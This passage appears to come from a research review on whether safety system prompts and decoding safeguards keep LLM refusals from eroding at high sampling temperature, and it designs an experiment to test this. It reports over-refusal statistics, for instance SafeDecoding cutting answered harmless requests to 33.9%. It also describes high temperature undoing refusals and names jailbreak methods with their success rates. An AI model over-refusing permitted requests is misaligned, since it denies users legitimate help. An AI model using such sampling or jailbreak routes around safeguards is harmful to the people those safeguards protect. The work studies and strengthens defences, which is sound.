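*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) added a refusal direction to the activations of requests that the models would otherwise accept. Refusals generally increased, strongly in Llama models and less in Gemma models. Zheng and colleagues instead replaced the words of a safety prompt with adjustable numbers, and trained these to move harmful requests along the refusal direction and harmless ones the opposite way. When they started from the Llama 2 prompt, this reduced compliance with a separate set of harmful requests from 10.3% to 1.4%.

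Usama and Chang also ran each model with a system prompt and replaced some of its activations with those from a run without one. In 16 of 17 models, the output changed more when they replaced activations at the layers CKA had identified than at other layers. But they tested only coding queries and measured how much of the output looked like code, so the result is not evidence about refusals.

There is good evidence that ordinary safety prompts shift activations towards refusal and that an artificial shift in that direction causes refusals. Nobody has measured how much the shift from an ordinary prompt increases refusals at high temperature. That would require taking the same readouts under at least two system prompts and at several temperatures.

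Researchers can measure the margin at the first word without sampling. For later words, they could sample replies at each temperature under a minimal prompt, then run the same text through the model under a safety prompt. Because the text would be identical, any difference in the scores after an opening that didn't refuse would come from the system prompt. To test whether this shift causes refusals to return, they could copy it into the run with the minimal prompt and see whether the model refuses again.

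## Safeguards built into decoding

An operator who runs the model can also protect refusals by changing how the software picks tokens. One such method was designed specifically to stop high temperature from removing refusals, so it is the natural alternative to a safety prompt.

### A greedy test before sampling

In refusal-gated decoding, a method from Howard and colleagues, the software starts a reply with greedy decoding to check whether the model would refuse without randomness. If the model refuses, the software returns that refusal. If not, it discards the trial reply and samples a new one at high temperature.

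The probe can be short because refusals tend to open in the same few ways. For each model, the software keeps a list of known refusal openings. Some are stock phrases and others come from the model's own refusals. The researchers added an opening from a model's refusals only if at least 98% of the replies that began with it were refusals. The method then works as follows:

1. The model processes the prompt, and the software stores the intermediate results in a cache.
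2. The model writes up to three tokens greedily. After each one, the software checks whether the text matches a known refusal opening or could still turn into one.
3. If the text no longer fits any opening, the software discards the probe and samples a fresh reply from the cached prompt.
4. If the text still fits after three tokens, greedy decoding continues. The software returns the reply once it is complete, or goes back to step 3 if the text stops fitting.

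Suppose the pharmacy's assistant runs at T=2 and each word is one token. A customer asks how to get codeine without a prescription. The probe begins "I'm sorry but", which matches a known opening, so the model finishes the refusal greedily and the customer receives it. Another customer asks what helps with a blocked nose. The probe's first word, "I", could still become "I cannot", but the second, "recommend", matches no opening on the list, so the software drops both words and samples a reply at T=2.

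The gate does not change the probabilities of the second customer's possible replies. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so the prompt alone determines whether the software releases a request, and the software never inspects or rejects a sampled reply. Keeping "I recommend" as the start of the answer, or redrawing samples that looked unsafe, would change those probabilities.

At T=2, the gate raised the average share of greedy refusals preserved from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused requests with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples fell from 14.5–38.2% to 1.5–11.9%, depending on the model. For requests that the models answer, the median response time rose by 2.2% to 4.3% across the three temperatures. First writing a complete greedy reply preserved no more refusals and nearly doubled the response time.

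### What the gate misses

The gate fails when it misses a greedy refusal and the sampled reply then doesn't refuse. It missed 20.3% of Qwen2.5's refusals, but only about a fifth of the resulting samples didn't refuse, so 4.3% of refusals were lost overall. It missed 2.5% of Llama 3.1's refusals, and although about 40% of those samples didn't refuse, the overall loss was 1.1%.

Across the seven models, the gate missed 715 refusals. Of these, 37% opened by deflecting, for example with a statement of the assistant's purpose, and 26% opened by objecting to the request. Another 25% were explicit refusals that used wording not on the list, such as "No, I cannot".

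A looser gate would catch more of these but would also turn answers into refusals. On Llama 3.1, Howard and colleagues tried one that could switch the probe to a refusal opening if such openings had a combined probability of at least 5%. On WildJailbreak, preservation at T=2 rose from 98.5% to 99.3%. On JailbreakBench, where preservation was already complete, the share of requests the model handled as the dataset intended fell from 89.4% to 84.0%.

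They had more success with a variant that first uses the readout described earlier to estimate the chance of a refusal. If the estimate is very high, the software returns the greedy reply, and if it is very low, sampling starts at once. Only the remaining requests need a probe. This variant preserved about as many refusals and added at most 0.5% to the median response time. For six of the seven models, however, the researchers computed the activations in advance and did not count the time this took. On Llama 3.1, where they did count it, the added time was 0.2%.

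Both versions also preserve the mistakes the model makes under greedy decoding. The gate adds no protection if the model already answers a harmful request, and it keeps any wrongful refusal of a harmless one. On JailbreakBench at T=2, Gemma-4-E4B answered 76.6% of the harmless requests under ordinary sampling but only 68.5% with the gate, because high temperature had been undoing some of its over-refusals.

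Other methods monitor the whole reply and could catch harmful answers that the gate lets through. *TrajGuard* (2026), for example, tracks the model's activations during generation and can interrupt a reply that appears to be turning harmful.

### Sending flagged requests to greedy decoding

A simpler approach is to classify each request before the model replies, then use greedy decoding if the classifier flags the request as harmful and sample as usual if it doesn't. Howard and colleagues tested two separate language models as classifiers, Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral, and a probe called TPC that uses the target model's activations.

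| | Answered JailbreakBench requests sent to greedy decoding | Added median response time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 6–14% | 4.5–18.7% |
| Shieldstral | 40–53% | 1.1–3.1% |
| TPC | 61–77% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Refusal-gated decoding | 0–1.3% | 2.2–4.3% |

Shieldstral and TPC preserved about as many refusals as the gate, and Llama Guard 4 generally preserved fewer. Their main drawback is that they triggered greedy decoding for many requests that the model would have answered. JailbreakBench makes this hard to avoid because its harmless requests cover the same subjects as its harmful ones.

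A mistaken flag is less serious here than in a system that blocks flagged requests, because the model still answers a harmless request, only without the variety that the operator wanted from a high temperature. But because this routing doesn't block flagged requests, it can't stop the model from answering a harmful request that it would answer under greedy decoding.

### Steering the first two tokens

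Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) took a different approach in *SafeDecoding*, one that can create refusals the model would not make by itself. They designed it to defend against jailbreaks, requests written to trick a model into complying. They first trained a copy of the model, called the expert, on the original model's refusals of 36 harmful requests. The expert refuses much more readily than the original.

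For the first two tokens of each reply, the software combines the two models' probabilities. It considers only tokens that rank highly in both models and gives token $i$ the value

$$P_i = p_i + \alpha(q_i - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the original model's probability, $q_i$ is the expert's, and $\alpha$ is 3 by default. The original model writes the rest of the reply alone.

The formula strongly favours refusal. Suppose, for example, that the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 99% and "Sorry" 1%, while the expert gives them 80% and 20%. The formula gives "Sure" 42% and "Sorry" 58%, so the software picks "Sorry" even though both models rate "Sure" as far more likely. When the original model almost never refuses, the software picks "Sorry" if the expert gives it more than about 17%.

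Xu and colleagues compared their method with a safety reminder placed in the system prompt and repeated after the user's message. The table gives the success rates of five kinds of jailbreak against Vicuna, an older model with weak safety training.

| Jailbreak | No defence | Safety reminder | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 42% | 4% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 70% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 48% | 4% |
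| DeepInception | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SAP30 | 83% | 45% | 9% |

The researchers counted an attack as successful unless the reply contained a stock refusal phrase, which favours a method that steers replies towards such phrases. But GPT-4's harmfulness ratings for the replies also fell sharply, so the advantage over the reminder is probably real. The researchers used greedy decoding for these tests and found that the defence weakened slightly with top-p sampling. In 31 of 250 replies, the model refused at first and then complied. This could happen more often at high temperature, since the method protects only the first two tokens.

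Howard and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on Llama 3.1 at T=2, choosing the first two tokens greedily and sampling the rest. SafeDecoding preserved 98.0% to 99.7% of greedy refusals, about as many as the gate. It also made the model refuse far more requests of both kinds.

| Llama 3.1 at T=2 | SafeDecoding | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, JailbreakBench | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| Harmful requests refused, WildJailbreak | 93.4% | 75.7% |
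| Harmless requests answered, JailbreakBench | 33.9% | 86.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 56.2% | 86.5% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 70.9% | 91.9% |

The expert in this test came from Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1, so a better-matched one might have caused less over-refusal. Xu and colleagues found that the method lowered scores on a test of general usefulness by only 1% for Vicuna and 5% for Llama 2, but that test uses ordinary questions, which are much less likely to trigger a mistaken refusal. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) reports that SafeDecoding kept a model helpful but made it only slightly safer, while a one-sentence safety reminder improved safety more clearly. That study used different expert models, and the choice of expert probably matters a great deal.

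### Amplifying the system prompt

The operator can also use decoding to strengthen the system prompt's effect. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) run the model twice for each token, once with the operator's prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant." They multiply the difference between the two sets of scores by a chosen strength, β, and add the result to the scores from the operator's prompt.

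In the two-token model, this has a simple effect. If a safety prompt adds D to the refusal margin m, the amplified margin is

$$m + (1+\beta)D$$

With a margin of 4 and D=2, the ordinary safety prompt gives a 95.3% refusal rate at T=2. Amplifying it with β=1 raises the margin to 8 and the refusal rate to 98.2%, the same rate as at T=1 without a safety prompt. Amplification could therefore make up for a prompt too weak to offset the temperature.

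Dong and colleagues ran all their tests at T=0, and none of them measured refusals of harmful requests. The closest is a smaller version of OffTopicEval, the test of whether assistants stay within their service. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Strength | Legitimate requests accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| β=0 | 98.9% | 17.9% | 1.4% |
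| β=1 | 72.5% | 60.6% | 15.4% |
| β=2 | 43.9% | 80.7% | 30.4% |

The paper claims that acceptance of legitimate requests stays stable or increases, but its results show a decline in all five models. Amplifying the prompt's effects also amplifies any over-refusal it causes. Running the model twice per token also roughly doubles the computation.

*ROSE Doesn't Do That* (2024) applies the same idea to safety by contrasting a safety prompt with a "reverse" prompt that encourages harmful replies. *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024) instead reduces over-refusal by measuring how a safety prompt shifts the model's predictions towards refusal, then subtracting that shift.

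### How a safety prompt compares

| | Can add refusals the model would not make greedily | Effect on harmless requests | Added response time | Needs control of the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | Yes | Can change any answer and cause over-refusal | About 1% | No |
| Refusal-gated decoding | No | Fixes greedy over-refusals in place and leaves other replies unchanged | 2.2–4.3% | Yes |
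| Classifier routing | No | Makes flagged answers less varied | 0.6–18.7% | Partly |
| SafeDecoding | Yes | Can cause heavy over-refusal | 3–7% | Yes, and an expert model |

The time for the safety prompt comes from Xu and colleagues' reminder, and a long prompt written for a specific deployment could take more. Safety prompts may cause over-refusal only on requests that sound dangerous. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which studied diffusion models that generate text by a different process, found that a safety reminder raised refusals on XSTest by 8.3 percentage points, while refusals of ordinary science, maths and coding questions stayed below 1%.

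The gate is the better choice for an operator who is satisfied with what the model refuses under greedy decoding. It recovers most of the lost refusals and has been tested at T=2, whereas a safety prompt would also change replies that were already fine. A safety prompt makes more sense when the model answers requests that the operator's service should decline, because the gate can't help with those.

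Operators who use a commercial API usually can't install a gate, but some could imitate one if the API still accepts a temperature setting. They could send each request at T=0 with a limit of a few tokens and check whether the reply begins as a refusal. If it does, they would request the full reply at T=0. Otherwise, they would request a new one at high temperature. The second request would add delay, and the provider might charge for processing the prompt twice.

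### Using both

An operator could use a safety prompt to change what the model refuses and the gate to keep high-temperature sampling from undoing those refusals. The software would run the greedy probe with the safety prompt in place. Howard and colleagues did not test the gate with different system prompts, so the benefits of combining them are inferred from how the two methods work.

The earlier example of 100 harmful requests shows why the combination could work well. Half the requests have a refusal margin of 6 and half have −1, and the safety prompt again adds 2 to each margin. The table gives the expected number of refusals at T=2 if the gate recognises every greedy refusal.

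| | Ordinary sampling | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 67 | 69 |
| Safety prompt | 80 | 100 |

The gate adds 2 refusals without the safety prompt and 20 with it, because it protects the weak refusals that the prompt creates. If the gate missed 8 of the 100 refusals, which is close to its average miss rate in the experiments, the total would still be about 98.

The combination would also make some over-refusal worse. If the prompt raises the margin of a harmless question from −0.5 to 1.5, ordinary sampling at T=2 would refuse it 68% of the time, but the gate would refuse it every time. The gate also wouldn't help the parent who asks about paracetamol. The greedy reply is an answer, so the gate passes the question to ordinary sampling, which can still produce a refusal.

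Xu and colleagues tested a safety prompt with another decoding method, SafeDecoding. Adding it to Llama 2 running with Meta's original safety prompt cut the success rate of PAIR jailbreaks from 18% to 4%. They did not repeat the test without the prompt, so the result doesn't show what the prompt contributed. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble* combined safety reminders with methods from a group that includes safety training and SafeDecoding, on models that take images as well as text. The combinations made the models safer than either method alone did, but also less helpful. A gate should reduce helpfulness less because it doesn't push the model any further towards refusal under greedy decoding.

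An operator who combines the two would need to rebuild the list of refusal openings with the safety prompt in place, because the prompt may change how refusals begin. The pharmacy's deployment-specific prompt could make this easier, since it requires every refusal to start with "I can't help with that". If the model follows that instruction, the gate should miss fewer refusals, which would help most with a model like Qwen2.5. The variant that reads activations would also need recalibrating, because safety prompts shift those activations.

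## The experiment that would answer the question

Testing whether a safety prompt restores lost refusals requires running every system prompt at every temperature on the same requests. Nobody appears to have published such a study with temperatures above 1. A few studies vary both the prompt and the temperature, and their gaps show what a better test needs.

### The closest existing studies

d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, varied the system prompt and the temperature together, but they were searching for good settings and did not measure what each setting does. Their program tries to make a model's replies less harmful and more relevant. It can choose one of three one-sentence safety prompts, such as "You are a safe assistant.", and any temperature from 0.2 to 1, along with the truncation settings, the repetition penalty and the maximum length of a reply. It works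 with 20 combinations at a time over 15 rounds and builds each round from the best combinations so far.

The program significantly reduced harmful replies from Qwen3.5 0.8B, a very small model, on the two requests the researchers tried. The repetition penalty mattered most, and the best combinations all set it below 1, which encourages repetition. The researchers did not report how any prompt performed at any particular temperature.

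Their data would be a poor guide to this anyway. All three prompts instruct the model to behave safely, so there is no minimal prompt to compare them with. The search also concentrates on combinations that have done well, so a temperature may look good only because it was paired with a good prompt. It scores each combination on just five replies, so one that produces harmful replies half the time still has a 3% chance of producing none. Among 300 such combinations, about nine would look perfect by luck, and the search would tend to keep them.

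*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested temperatures above 1 but did not vary the system prompt in that test. The team sampled a version of OLMo 3 7B, an open-weight model, at temperatures up to 1.6 with a top-p of 0.9. Some of the harmful requests came from *SORRY-Bench* (2024), which has its own judge model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 also labeled the replies.

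| OLMo 3 7B on SORRY-Bench | T=0 | T=1 | T=1.3 | T=1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.9% | 3.4% | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Fulfilled requests, SORRY-Bench's judge | 14.7% | 15.6% | 5.7% | 0.0% |

Between T=1 and T=1.3, unsafe replies more than doubled according to one judge, while fulfilled requests fell by almost two thirds according to SORRY-Bench's judge. Latif and colleagues attribute the zero at T=1.6 to degenerate text. A researcher who used only SORRY-Bench's judge might have concluded that high temperature makes the model safer.

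The same researchers trained another model with a safety system prompt in place and tested it without one. They acknowledge that the results don't isolate the effect of removing the prompt, because the checks with the prompt also used different requests and sampling settings from the final test.

*SORRY-Bench* covers system prompts and temperature in separate experiments. *Mood Matters* (2026) uses the recommended settings for each model family, so Qwen2.5 runs at T=0.7 with its default system prompt, a sentence about Qwen, and Llama 3 runs at T=0.6 with no system prompt. The two models also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either setting. Howard and colleagues cite 2023 work by Huang and colleagues as early evidence that sampling settings alone can weaken refusals.

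The best template is the grid that Prasad and Pal used for quantization and temperature, extended to T=2.

### Five kinds of system prompt

The experiment needs five system prompts, each of which has a purpose:

- **None.** The system block is empty. Comparing this with the minimal prompt shows whether a bland sentence already changes refusals.
- **Minimal.** "You are a helpful assistant." This is the baseline for measuring lost refusals.
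- **Neutral.** This text is as long as a safety prompt but has no safety content. If it raises refusals as much as the safety prompt does, the safety wording is not the cause.
- **Generic safety.** This asks for safe behaviour in general terms.
- **Deployment-specific safety.** Comparing this with the generic safety prompt shows whether naming a service's own dangers adds anything.

The generic safety prompt for the pharmacy has 24 words. A neutral prompt of the same length could be:

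> You are a helpful assistant. Write in British English. Give times in the 24-hour clock and prices in pounds, and keep your paragraphs short.

The deployment-specific prompt has 66 words, so it needs a longer neutral version. That version could describe the pharmacy's services and opening hours without telling the assistant to decline anything. This would control for the pharmacy role, which may itself change refusals, as well as for length. The researcher should match the prompts' lengths in tokens rather than words, since the model processes text as tokens.

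An empty system prompt can be hard to arrange because software may add its own text. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compares a safety prompt with no safety prompt at T=0.2, but the software added a directive to Qwen's system message in both conditions. Because the message was never empty, the paper calls the second condition "no safety prompt" rather than no system message.

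A model's recommended prompt is not always minimal either. *Mood Matters* lists one for Tulu 3, another open-weight model, that describes the model as "a helpful and harmless AI Assistant". The word "harmless" alone might change whether the model refuses. A researcher should therefore write the minimal prompt rather than rely on a default, and save the full text that the model receives in every condition.

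### Temperatures, truncation and models

The temperatures should be 0, 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2. Greedy decoding (T=0) is the baseline, and T=0.7 allows comparison with earlier studies, including *SORRY-Bench*. Any loss between T=0 and T=1 comes from sampling alone. Howard and colleagues found the largest losses at the two highest settings.

The main experiment should use one truncation rule throughout. Top-k with k=20 is a good candidate because it gives the same result whether it is applied before or after temperature scaling. Min-p would be a poor choice because a small change in the refusal margin can make it remove the complying token. A pilot would have to confirm that top-k alone keeps the text coherent at T=2. The researcher should also turn off repetition penalties.

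A second stage can then vary truncation by repeating the minimal prompt and the two safety prompts at T=1 and T=2 with top-p and min-p, each applied before and after temperature scaling. If a safety prompt helps under only one of these rules, the benefit depends on the software as well as the prompt.

Tests at T=1 can't replace this stage. In the OLMo experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled as unsafe 3.4% of SORRY-Bench replies sampled with top-p, 4.1% with top-k and 3.0% with min-p, all at T=1. Two greedy OLMo runs differed almost as much, at 3.9% and 3.0%. The three sampling rules could still differ greatly at T=2, where they have many more plausible tokens to remove.

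The second stage should also include two paraphrases of each safety prompt, because small changes in wording can turn refusals into answers. It could add refusal-gated decoding as a condition to show whether a prompt and a gate work better together.

The experiment would need models from more than one family, because the effect of temperature can differ between families, as it did in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. Llama, Qwen and Gemma would be a sensible minimum, since high-temperature results already exist for all three.

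Reasoning should stay off in the main experiment, because it can change refusals by itself. Latif and colleagues ran four sizes of Qwen3 under greedy decoding with reasoning off and on. The share of unsafe answers was higher with reasoning on for all four, rising from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the 8-billion one, though the second increase could be chance. If reasoning were on in only some conditions, it could hide an effect of the prompt or be mistaken for one.

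### The requests

The experiment needs harmful requests to test whether the safety prompt restores refusals, and harmless ones to measure how often it causes mistaken refusals. The harmless requests should include questions that sound dangerous, such as the parent's question about paracetamol, because a safety prompt is most likely to make the model refuse those by mistake.

The third group consists of borderline requests, where reasonable people could disagree about whether the model should refuse. These are likely to have small margins, so both temperature and the prompt may affect them strongly. Larsen found that copyright requests were by far the least stable category. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89.3% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of each request's 20 labels agreed. None of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable.

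The mix of topics can therefore decide the result. A test set with many copyright requests would show a large effect of temperature, while one about self-harm might show almost none. The researcher should fix the number of requests in each category before the experiment and report results for each category separately. Human raters should choose the borderline requests by their content. Requests chosen because a model had answered them inconsistently would include some that were inconsistent only by chance, and those would look more stable when tested again.

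The harmful group should contain both requests specific to the pharmacy, such as how to misuse a medicine, and general ones, such as writing a threatening letter. This would show whether the deployment-specific prompt helps only with the dangers it names. Off-topic requests, such as for a cake recipe, belong in a separate group, because declining them is neither a safety success nor an over-refusal.

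### Ten replies and three labels

The researcher should sample at least ten replies to each request in every condition. Broadwater points out that with only one reply, a request's measured failure rate is either 0 or 1, so the researcher can't distinguish a request that fails half the time from one that always fails.

Averages can hide this difference too. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sampled replies to 100 harmful requests under different decoding settings. As the temperature rose, the average chance that a single reply complied stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the chances for individual requests spread out considerably.

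They also warn against comparing rates that measure different things, and give the example of a drug trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. A study of refusals would make the same mistake if it compared the failure rate of single replies under one prompt with the share of requests that fail at least once in ten attempts under another. The study can report the single-reply rate for customers who ask once and the ten-attempt rate for users who keep trying, as long as it compares the prompts on the same measure.

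Greedy decoding needs repeated runs as well. In the two greedy runs of OLMo, only 63% of the SORRY-Bench replies were character-for-character identical. Latif and colleagues also compared a retrained version of another model with the original in two greedy tests. The retrained version's unsafe rate was 3.0 percentage points higher in one test and 5.5 points lower in the other.

Each repetition of each request should have its own random seed, so that one unlucky seed can't affect many requests. The researcher can reuse the same seeds for all five system prompts, so that some of the random variation cancels out in the comparison.

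Every reply needs three separate labels:

- **Refusal.** Does the reply decline the request? Howard and colleagues told their human raters to count a reply as a refusal if it declines the central request, explicitly or implicitly. A reply that attempts the task with warnings is not a refusal.
- **Harm.** Does the reply contain dangerous help? In an example from d'Aloisio and colleagues, the model declined to explain how to build a fake banking site but then outlined how to construct a website. A refusal label alone would miss the second part.
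- **Degeneration.** Is the reply too garbled or repetitive to use?

Without the third label, garbled text could be mistaken for safe behavior. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance at T=1, the highest temperature in that study, and suggests that the model's output may simply have become less coherent.

The degeneration detector should not penalise the short, uniform refusals that the pharmacy's deployment-specific prompt encourages. Howard and colleagues reduced this risk by flagging text with unusually low or high variety only when a small language model also assigned it low probability. A stock refusal is repetitive but highly probable, so this part of their detector would not flag it.

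The judges should see the request and the reply but not the system prompt or temperature. People should also check a sample of labels from every condition, because judge errors that are more common under one prompt could look like an effect of that prompt.

### Formulas for the two meanings of "restore"

Let $R_M(T)$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses with the minimal prompt at temperature T, and $R_S(T)$ the share with a safety prompt. Level recovery measures how much of the lost total the safety prompt brings back:

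$$\text{level recovery} = \frac{R_S(T) - R_M(T)}{R_M(0) - R_M(T)}$$

A value of 100% means that the total is back where it was under greedy decoding with the minimal prompt. Reduced erosion measures whether raising the temperature now removes fewer refusals:

$$\text{reduced erosion} = [R_M(0) - R_M(T)] - [R_S(0) - R_S(T)]$$

This is the interaction between the prompt and the temperature, in percentage points. It is zero when raising the temperature removes as many refusals with the safety prompt as without it.

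In the invented pharmacy example, the minimal prompt gives 90 refusals out of 100 under greedy decoding and 80 at T=2. A safety prompt that gives 100 and 90 refusals has a level recovery of 100% and a reduced erosion of zero. The weaker prompt gives 91 and 87, so its level recovery is 70% and its reduced erosion is six points.

Level recovery is unreliable when a higher temperature removes few refusals. For Gemma-4-12B on JailbreakBench, raising the temperature to 2 left the refusal rate unchanged, so the formula would divide by zero. In such cases the researcher should report only the refusal rates.

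### Percentage points or log-odds

A safety prompt can appear to reduce the loss of refusals in one unit and increase it in another. Suppose that raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers refusals from 90% to 80% under the minimal prompt and from 98% to 94% under a safety prompt. In percentage points, the safety prompt seems to offer protection, since the loss is 4 points instead of 10.

The failures show a different picture. They double under the minimal prompt, from 10% to 20%, but triple under the safety prompt, from 2% to 6%. Log-odds capture this kind of relative change:

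$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

By this measure, refusals fall more under the safety prompt (1.14) than under the minimal prompt (0.81).

Percentage points matter more to the operator, but log-odds are closer to what happens inside the model. In the two-token model, the log-odds of refusal equal the refusal margin divided by the temperature, so raising T from 1 to 2 halves them under any prompt. A prompt with a special effect at high temperature should therefore keep more than half of its log-odds.

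In this example, the minimal prompt keeps 63% of its log-odds and the safety prompt keeps 71%. So the same four refusal rates can show the safety prompt losing less than the minimal prompt in percentage points, more in log-odds, and less as a share of log-odds. The halving rule applies to single requests, and an average over many requests may not follow it. To test for a special effect, the researcher should apply the rule to each request separately or measure the margins directly.

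The researcher should choose the main unit before seeing the results. Percentage points are better for a study meant to guide operators, but the researcher should also report the log-odds.

### Which refusals to follow

As in the earlier two-token example, a safety prompt can lower greedy-refusal preservation by adding fragile refusals. Under greedy decoding, a model might refuse 80 of 100 harmful requests with the minimal prompt and 95 with a safety prompt. For simplicity, this example assumes that if the model answers a request under greedy decoding, it never refuses that request at T=2.

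| | Refused greedily | Still refused at T=2 | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 80 | 73.6 | 92.0% |
| Safety prompt, all refusals | 95 | 86.6 | 91.2% |
| Safety prompt, the original 80 | 80 | 77.6 | 97.0% |
| Safety prompt, the 15 new ones | 15 | 9.0 | 60.0% |

With the safety prompt, preservation falls from 92.0% to 91.2%, even though the model refuses 13 more requests at T=2 and keeps more of its original refusals. Reduced erosion has the same problem. It is −2 points, because temperature removes 8.4 refusals with the safety prompt and 6.4 without it, yet level recovery is about 203%.

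The researcher should therefore track the requests that the model refuses under the minimal prompt. Here, the share of these refusals that survive high-temperature sampling rises from 92% to 97% with the safety prompt. They should still report the 15 new refusals and the total for all 100 requests, since an operator benefits from new refusals even if they are less reliable.

The runs that select the group must be separate from the runs that measure it. Otherwise the minimal prompt starts at an artificial 100% refusal rate and appears to lose refusals as soon as sampling begins. The researcher could select only requests that the model refuses in at least nine of ten greedy runs, then test all the prompts in new runs, including new greedy ones.

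### How many requests

Suppose the researcher wants to detect the difference between a fall from 98% to 92% under the minimal prompt and a fall from 99% to 97% under a safety prompt. The losses are six points and two points, so the reduced erosion, δ, is four points. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent requests in each of the four conditions is

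$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \sum p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

The sum runs over the four refusal rates and comes to 0.132. With δ=0.04, n is about 650.

Detecting an effect half as large would take about four times as many requests. Testing both safety prompts against the minimal one, with a stricter threshold to allow for two chances of a false positive, would raise the original number to about 785. Drawing a separate conclusion about the pharmacy's own dangers would take about 650 requests involving those dangers alone.

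The number of requests needed also depends on the unit. In log-odds, the two losses from the same four rates differ by only 0.33, and detecting that difference would take about 14,400 requests per condition. At a refusal rate of 99%, 650 requests yield only six or seven failures, too few to estimate the odds precisely.

Ten replies to each of 65 requests would not be a substitute for 650 requests, because replies to the same request tend to get the same label. If ρ is the correlation between two such labels, n requests with k replies each provide about as much information as

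$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent requests. With ρ=0, every reply counts in full. With ρ=1, all replies to a request get the same label, and the extra ones add nothing.

In the earlier illustration, a model always refuses 80 of 100 requests and fails on each of the other 20 in 40% of attempts. Here ρ is about 0.35, so ten replies to one request provide as much information as single replies to about 2.4 independent requests. Even an unlimited number of replies would be equivalent to only 2.9. Under greedy decoding, ρ is close to one, and repeated runs do little more than check for noise.

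According to the formula, about 270 requests with ten replies each might be enough, but ρ varies with the model, prompt and temperature, so planning for 650 different requests is safer. Near-duplicates don't count as different requests, and Larsen removed them by comparing the text of every pair.

The calculation assumes a different set of requests in each condition. Using the same 650 requests in every condition will usually give more precise results, because differences between easy and hard requests partly cancel out. To estimate the uncertainty, the researcher can follow Latif and colleagues, who repeatedly drew new random sets of requests from their data, keeping all the replies to each request together.

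A main experiment with 650 harmful, 300 harmless and 300 borderline requests would require 312,500 replies per model (1,250 requests × 5 prompts × 5 temperatures × 10 replies). That is close to the total Prasad and Pal collected across nine models, so the experiment is feasible but expensive. With 300 harmless requests, it could detect a rise in over-refusal from 5% to 12%, but not a much smaller one.

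A result near zero would rule out a large effect of the prompt on erosion, but not a small one. With 650 independent requests per condition and refusal rates like those above, the 95% margin of error is about 2.8 points in either direction.

### What each result would mean

In every row of this table, the refusal rate for harmful requests under the minimal prompt falls from 90% under greedy decoding to 80% at T=2. The first column shows the refusal rates under the safety prompt at the same two temperatures.

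| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | The safety prompt has no visible effect on total refusals. |
| 100% to 90% | The prompt restores the original total, but temperature removes as many refusals as before. |
| 91% to 87% | The prompt reduces the loss from temperature but does not restore the original total. |
| 98% to 94% | The prompt more than restores the total and reduces the loss in points. A wider refusal margin could explain this without any special effect at high temperature. |
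| 97% to 80% | The prompt helps only under greedy decoding, so a greedy test would overstate its value at T=2. |
| The neutral text raises refusals as much as the safety prompt does | The safety wording is not responsible for the gain. |
| Refusals of harmless requests rise as well | At least part of the gain comes from a greater readiness to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. |
| Refusals rise and degenerate text falls, but harmful answers are as common as before | The prompt makes replies more coherent without making the service safer. |
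| The prompt helps with min-p but not with top-k | The gain depends on truncation and may disappear on other software. |
| The deployment-specific prompt beats the generic one only on the pharmacy's own dangers | Naming a danger helps with that danger but does not make refusals steadier in general. |
| The results differ between model families | There is no general answer, and operators need to test the model they use. |
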